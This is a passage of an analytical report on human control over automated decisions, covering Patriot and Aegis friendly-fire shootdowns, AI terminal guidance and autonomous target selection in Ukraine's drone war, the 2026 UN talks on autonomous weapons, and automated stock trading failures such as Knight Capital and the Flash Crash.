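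The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types used worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that didn't show in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have answered an unencrypted signal either.

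The crew had little other information to check the computer's output against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Ministry of Defence estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left for a useful decision. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been right, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

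A person decided to fire but had almost no independent evidence about what the object was. The US investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Pilots had also become wary of Patriot. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

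On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading towards it. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident that the track was a missile. The centre ordered a launch, and two Patriot missiles killed White.

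The agreement between the sites was weak evidence because the batteries had the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks".

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own radar and found the F/A-18.

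If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is compatible with his version. In his version, the safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident contributed to the second, because the step that made a launcher ready now also fired it.

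Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare errors and rarer enemies

Patriot also did its job in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

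But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two wrongful shootdowns were about one for every 20,000 flights, an error rate that could easily go unnoticed in a test. Yet American Patriots had only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, many alarms will be false even if the classifier is very accurate.

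The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face in Iraq. Their training was also poorly suited to Iraq because, according to the Ministry of Defence, it had concentrated on recognising threats and not on spotting false alarms.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general responsible for the Army's air-defence branch, asked how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had already shown in the laboratory how hard it is to stay alert through long periods of boredom.

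Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and supervise an automatic system that monitored the engines but sometimes missed faults. The volunteers caught only 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. The volunteers could therefore see the faults, but constant reliability led them to shift their attention to their other tasks.

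In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some of their 80 students a computer aid that announced important events and recommended actions. They told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

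The volunteers had nothing at stake, and their machines failed far more often than a fielded weapon should. Fear of killing a colleague might make a soldier more careful. But a soldier may go a whole career without seeing a false alarm in combat, and Patriot crews had no perfectly reliable gauge to check the computer's classification against. Missed errors also raise the review threshold, because a supervisor who has stopped looking is less worth keeping.

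Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if "a warm body" was at the controls.

### The Vincennes

Fifteen years before the Patriot accidents, an American crew made a deadlier mistake even though their system was giving them mostly correct information. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was confronting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Iran and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

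The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The crew had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to the decision to fire. That was several times longer than the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado, even by the higher estimate.

Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation. Ding puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. Its display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for showing the rate of change.

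The computer may also have misled the crew more directly. According to one reconstruction, it gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Alternatively, an operator may have read out the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

Better displays would probably have helped, but anyone who controls a weapon from inside a ship depends on displays. The Vincennes shootdown is therefore good evidence that human approval doesn't make a decision safe, but much weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. Aegis could also fire automatically, and whether it would have fired on the airliner depends on the rules its crew had set.

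A similar cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The ship's crew had mistaken two returning jets for anti-ship missiles, according to Task & Purpose. The crew of one jet ejected, and a missile narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg wrongly thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". In this case the system had not identified the jets as friendly or given the crew a correct picture, so the crew relied on their wrong assumption.

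### Taking control back

After White's death, the Air Force, which has authority over Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. People thus regained control over a lethal decision within days. Hawley says that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

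The Army later changed the Patriot system as well. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the improvised use of standby and removed the hazard that the officer had encountered in April 2003. The Defense Science Board had also called for operators to have more control.

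Giving operators the knowledge to use that control was harder. A crew that must consent to every shot has only nominal control if it can't tell when the computer is wrong. The Army added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire shootdowns in the exercises were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. The Army bought new training equipment but didn't adopt the more demanding teaching methods that his team considered most important. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had mastered this one.

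A later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may not have involved a Patriot, so it does not yet show whether newer Patriots are safer. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. The two governments had not yet explained what happened.

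The changes after 2003 show that people can take back a decision they have automated. They give the persistence claim little support, though, because people took control back from a machine that had just killed three airmen, not from one that had proved it could do the job. Taking back control also carried little risk at the time, since Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a large salvo of missiles, which would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

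## Attack drones in the war in Ukraine

The radio link to a small attack drone often fails seconds before impact, so the pilot may lose control even after judging the target well, whereas Patriot crews have too little time to judge a target. Russia and Ukraine both use software that finishes the attack when the link fails, and both are testing drones that also choose what to hit.

### Why the link fails near the target

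A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears video goggles and steers with a hand controller. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries the picture back. The drone explodes on impact, so it makes only one attack.

Radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so the pilot's link to the drone gets worse as the drone descends. Over flat ground, a pilot with an antenna on a five-metre mast could reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 50 kilometres away. Once the drone is a metre above the ground, the curve of the Earth reduces that range to about 13 kilometres, and hills, trees and buildings usually reduce it much more. A pilot can therefore lose the video feed as the drone dives at a truck, even if nobody is jamming the signal.

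Jamming makes this worse by drowning out the pilot's commands with noise. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer on a tank 100 metres from the drone arrives 10,000 times stronger than one from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. The pilot can switch frequencies or use a directional antenna, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone gets closer to the tank.

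Satellite links don't fully solve the problem. Operators control the Hornet strike drone through Starlink, but it can lose its signal in sharp turns and steep dives, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

### Locking on

The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies have been working since at least mid-2023 on drones that can recognise objects in video. One of the best-known products is the TFL-1, a small module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 14 to 18 seconds.

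The pilot flies the drone by video until a target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, finds the target in each new frame and steers the drone toward it. If the link to the pilot fails, the software keeps steering until impact. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares this tracking to a camera's autofocus.

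Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video of one such attack. The link drops several times. At 56 seconds the display shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm the target, and by 62 seconds it has locked on.

This is approval before action, but the pilot approves the attack earlier than if they flew the drone all the way to the target. A truck may be hard to identify from 400 metres. A pilot who could still see and steer might notice in the last few seconds that the truck is an ambulance, or that a soldier is surrendering, and turn the drone away, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

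The order in which software took over these tasks doesn't fit the order claim well. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand until they are near the target. Software thus took over the lethal final approach, because the link fails there, while people kept the safer work of flying the drone to that point. The Hellfire missile had already followed this pattern, although its crew can usually still divert it.

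### Navigating, following and choosing

News reports often call a drone "AI-controlled" without specifying what the software does. It may do any of three jobs, which leave people with very different amounts of control.

| Job | What the software does | What people still decide | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | Compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground to stay on a route | The route and the target | In use on some drones on both sides |
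| Following a chosen target | Steers towards an object that the pilot has marked | The target | In wide use on both sides |
| Choosing the target | Looks for certain types of object and attacks one | The area and the types of object | In trials on both sides, with heavier Russian use reported around one city |

People may have chosen a drone's target even when its autonomous navigation makes it look as if the drone did. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and attacked the bombers parked there. People had already decided which targets to attack, but 24 Канал reports that drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and struck by themselves.

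DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that software for the final approach was standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. Zhluktenko said more cautiously that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones have it, and that an operator still makes the final choice of target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found that AI performed separate functions but typically didn't find, select and attack targets without people.

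Both sides are testing drones with software that chooses targets. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

Some other systems are harder to classify. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Their software helps pick out a target from a stored database, and the drones can work with or without a pilot. That could mean that the drone chooses its own target, or only that it can finish an attack on a target a pilot has approved.

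Companies' forecasts are a poor guide to what armies use. In 2025 The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, described its module as the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot. The company expected its drones to be able to work on their own by the end of that year. In July 2026 DroneXL reported a deal to build the module into a drone called Kolibri. The module was still at the first step, in which a person picks every target.

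### Hit rates, cost and deliveries

The most reliable figures are for drones without automated guidance, because the people who reported them had nothing to sell. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in an FPV unit in Ukraine, found that 43% of his unit's sorties hit their target. The share fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions the unit had called off.

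Most figures for guided drones come from the manufacturer. Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that his company's module made strikes two to four times as effective and added only 10% to the cost. A unit's hit rate can rise fourfold only if it started below a quarter, so the upper figure can't apply to a unit as successful as Jajcay's. DroneXL (2024) put the hit rate of AI-guided systems above 80% without naming anyone who had measured it. A Forbes headline quoted by Euromaidan Press repeats the 80% figure but adds that human pilots are still better.

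RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches in a test of the module all hit their targets. This is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that hits 80% of the time would hit ten in a row about one time in nine. The test may also have been much easier than an attack on soldiers who are hiding and shooting back.

The guidance is cheap enough to be worth buying even if its maker exaggerates how well it works. DroneXL puts the price of a module at around $70, and UAS Vision at about $100. A complete night-vision drone with the module costs 48,000 hryvnias, or a little over $1,000, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. In a hypothetical example, if a drone without guidance costs $500 and hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $2,500. If guidance raises the price to $550 and the hit rate only to 25%, the cost per hit falls to $2,200. At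 a 40% hit rate, it falls to $1,375.

Figures for deliveries are scarcer. Azhnyuk spoke of supplying "a number of combat brigades", and other manufacturers have built the module into their own drones. *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* reports that one of these drones is ready for large-scale deliveries. The American company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so those kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of them.

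### Fibre-optic cable

Another way to beat jamming leaves the pilot in full control. The drone unwinds a spool of very thin optical fibre as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so a radio jammer can't disrupt them, and the picture stays sharp until impact even if the drone flies behind a hill or into a building. The drone also sends out no radio signals that could reveal it.

Russian troops began using fibre-optic drones in 2024 and used them heavily against Ukrainian supply roads in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine then built its own. Ten kilometres of fibre weighs roughly a kilogram, so the drone can carry less explosive. The fibre can also snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

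Both armies adopted fibre-optic control because it worked, and probably not because they wanted to keep a person in charge. But its success means that jamming doesn't force an army to give up human control of the last seconds of an attack. An army can keep that control by accepting a heavier drone with a shorter range, and both armies have found this worthwhile for many attacks.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

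On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays The New York Times' account. Russian operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software was supposed to choose a target there by itself. Engineers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

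The Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was flying the drone. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data wasn't encrypted, so they could see the stored images of the terrain and the code for the types of target.

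This account comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the attacks. The missing antennas are still strong evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. The claim that the software chose the final target depends more on how the experts interpret its code.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. But a person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision put civilians in the most danger. The immediate cause of the deaths also seems to have been bad flying rather than a bad choice of target. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, or seen people and turned away. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could supervise or stop it, and the only human control left was the limits set before launch.

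It is unclear how common such attacks are. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was already using these drones on a large scale. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) attributes the claim to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash". The New York Times, however, called the system experimental. Both could be right, since an army can test a weapon by using it in large numbers against one city.

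### Has competition moved the choice of target?

Competition has clearly moved control of the final approach from pilots to software. A side that steers by radio until impact loses more drones for each target it hits, while its enemy can avoid those losses with software for about $100 a drone. Even a commander who would prefer to keep a pilot in control to the end has a strong reason to buy it.

Jamming gives armies much less reason to automate the choice of target than the final approach, because of target lock. If the pilot can recognise a tank before the link fails, the software only has to finish the attack. Automating the choice becomes much more valuable when jamming reaches further than the pilot can see clearly. The pilot then loses the link before finding a target, and the army must use drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, give up the attack or let the drone choose.

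Two other pressures, a shortage of people and the risk of detection, bear more directly on the choice. Target lock and fibre still need a pilot for nearly every drone, whereas one person could send out dozens of drones that find their own targets. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that jamming is one reason for autonomy and letting an operator control more systems at once is another. Defenders often find drones by listening for their radio signals, and Zakharchenko warns that the Molniya may evade such early-warning systems.

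Ukraine's defence ministry claims to have technology, at least in development, that automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone, according to 24 Канал. The operator's only remaining task is to designate the target, though this would be a sensible choice to automate too, because a mistake usually wastes only an interceptor.

The best evidence that high-stakes tasks stay under human control is Ukraine's policy on long-range strikes. DroneXL reports that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets because these drones spend hours over civilian areas. This doesn't prove that Ukraine would keep the rule if machines chose targets well, since software that mistakes a bus for an army truck is also a good reason to wait. The tests in Crimea suggest that Ukraine wants to find out how well machines can choose.

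An army also has selfish reasons to have humans choose targets. Valle thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Near the front line, Russian and Ukrainian troops use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that attacked any armoured vehicle might kill its own side. Over an enemy city, a wrong choice mostly kills people other than the attacker's own. In terms of the review threshold, the attacker bears much less of the loss there, so it has less reason to have a human check the target. This may explain why Russia is testing its drones over Zaporizhzhia. It fits Ukraine's tests in Crimea less well, since Ukraine regards the people there as its own citizens.

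In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, fears that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting within a few years. The war so far supports a narrower conclusion, that because of competition pilots no longer control the last seconds of many attacks, but people still choose the target in most of these attacks. It is too early to know whether that will last.

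### The UN talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons could relieve some of this pressure by limiting both sides at once. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. The meeting ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

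The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding.

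Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. The UN General Assembly, which is outside the convention and where no country has a veto, passed the non-binding resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

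In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. To be banned, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn and develop by itself, among other conditions. The Molniya appears to meet the first of these conditions, but nothing in the reports suggests that it learns in flight.

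Several of the countries best able to build the weapons are among those most opposed to binding rules. They may fear that their rivals would build them anyway, though some may simply want the advantage for themselves. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

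Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the most common way humans lose control of attack drones. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked falls outside that definition, even though nobody may be able to stop it for the last 400 metres. Russia could argue that the Molniya also falls outside it, because an operator had selected the petrol station.

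## Stock trading

In stock trading, competition over speed removed people entirely from the decision to place an order, whereas jamming gave armies a reason to automate only the last seconds of an attack. Most individual trades are small, but together they make the stakes high.

### From the trading floor to programs

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did most of the trading in its listed companies by hand. A rule protected them from faster competitors. If the floor displayed the best price for a stock, other markets couldn't trade at a worse one, even though an order sent to the floor took seconds to fill. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended this protection for prices that people handled manually. The NYSE then began offering fully automated trading. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity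 Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to fill a small order at the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE offered automated trading for three of those years, so slowness probably isn't the only reason it lost business. But stocks listed on its rival Nasdaq had traded automatically for more than a decade, and an exchange that kept its human traders would have had to persuade customers to wait for them.

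Trades became smaller partly because programs split large orders. A pension fund that sold a million shares at once would push the price down, so a program sells them a few hundred at a time. A person may still decide to sell the shares, but the program determines when and where to sell each batch.

Programs also took over market making, the business of constantly offering to buy and sell a stock and earning the difference between the two prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) dates this change to the late 2000s. Investors gained from automation overall. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) write that automation clearly reduced trading costs, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The race for ever smaller speed advantages has been much less useful.

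### Why being slightly faster pays

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100.00 each. The price of a futures contract on the same index then jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.02. The first firm to buy at the old price gains $20, unless the market maker cancels the offer first. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a firm can gain the whole $20 if its order arrives a millionth of a second before the others.

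The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long such price gaps lasted between the Chicago futures and a large fund of this kind. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but exploiting the gaps remained just as profitable. The economists estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

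A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on, so people couldn't have won most of these races even in 2005. The shrinking gap therefore shows why people couldn't return to these races, not that programs were replacing them. A firm whose staff approved every order would lose every race, and a market maker whose staff approved every cancellation would keep selling at out-of-date prices.

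*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race for faster equipment as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would all save money if none bought faster equipment, but a firm that stops buying it loses to the rest. Investors pay for this because market makers charge more to cover their losses to faster rivals.

Measuring that cost requires records of the losing firms' failed attempts, which ordinary market data leave out. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's records for nine weeks of 2015 and found about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 company's shares. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds and gained about £2. Yet races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimated that the races cost investors about £50 for every £1 million traded, or roughly $5 billion a year in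 stock markets worldwide. They also estimated that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper by one standard measure.

The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and 2015 is a long time ago in trading. But *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago futures data, still relies on the London results because Chicago's public data don't include failed attempts.

Exchanges could end the race for speed by collecting orders for a short interval and matching them all at a single price. With an interval of a tenth of a second, for example, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter. A person still could not approve an order in that time, so programs would continue to handle individual orders.

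### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release cost Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

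In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had time to find the fault before the market opened at 9.30. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

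When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its trading also distorted prices for everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

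Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in one account. Their monitoring screen couldn't stop orders, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's $2 million limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

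Knight's staff had far more time to act than a Patriot crew has to decide whether to fire, and they could have disconnected SMARS from the market. But nobody had told them when to do that, and they didn't know which part of the system was at fault, so they supervised it in little more than name.

Having people approve each order wouldn't have been a practical safeguard. If each check took ten seconds, Knight would have needed almost 15,000 people to approve 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Most of the trades would also have looked ordinary. The average trade was for about 100 shares, and the eventual loss works out at about $115 per trade. An automatic limit on the total position would have worked much better. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

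Knight also had a strong incentive to be careful, since it bore most of the loss itself (s in the review threshold was close to 1). A second technician could have checked the installation for very little money. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, but it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls more widely. Liability doesn't make a firm check its machines if the firm badly underestimates the chance of an error.

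### The Flash Crash

The combined actions of many firms caused the damage in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2.32 p.m., with prices already falling, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, when it combined manual trading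 with programs that took account of price and time.

At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover, but many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms' programs had paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

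Each firm that paused protected itself by giving the decision back to its staff, but together these firms left sellers with almost nobody to trade with. The exchange's pause stopped everyone at once, so sellers couldn't push the price down further while potential buyers decided what to do.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with fake orders, but economists disagree about how much he contributed. Whatever the main cause, a person had chosen to sell $4.1 billion of contracts through a program with no price limit.

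### Order checks, price bands and halts

The crash, which people still cite as a reason to regulate AI, led to new rules within weeks. On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved pauses in trading for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% in five minutes (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, 2010). In November it adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. In May 2012 it approved price bands for single stocks and revised the older rules for halting the whole market (SEC, *Investor Bulletin*).

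The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains how the bands and halts work now. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, describes the order checks.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block at the broker | An order would break a preset limit, such as one on size, price or capital | Software rejects the order |
| Soft block at the broker | An order looks unusual | Staff review the order and may release it |
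| Price band | A stock's price reaches a set distance from its average over the past five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in the stock pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when SMARS failed. Knight checked orders mostly before they reached SMARS, so it had no adequate check on the millions of orders that SMARS then created. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The price pauses worked better. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said they had stopped trading in some of the stocks and helped to limit the damage (statement reproduced in CMS, *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*, 2012).

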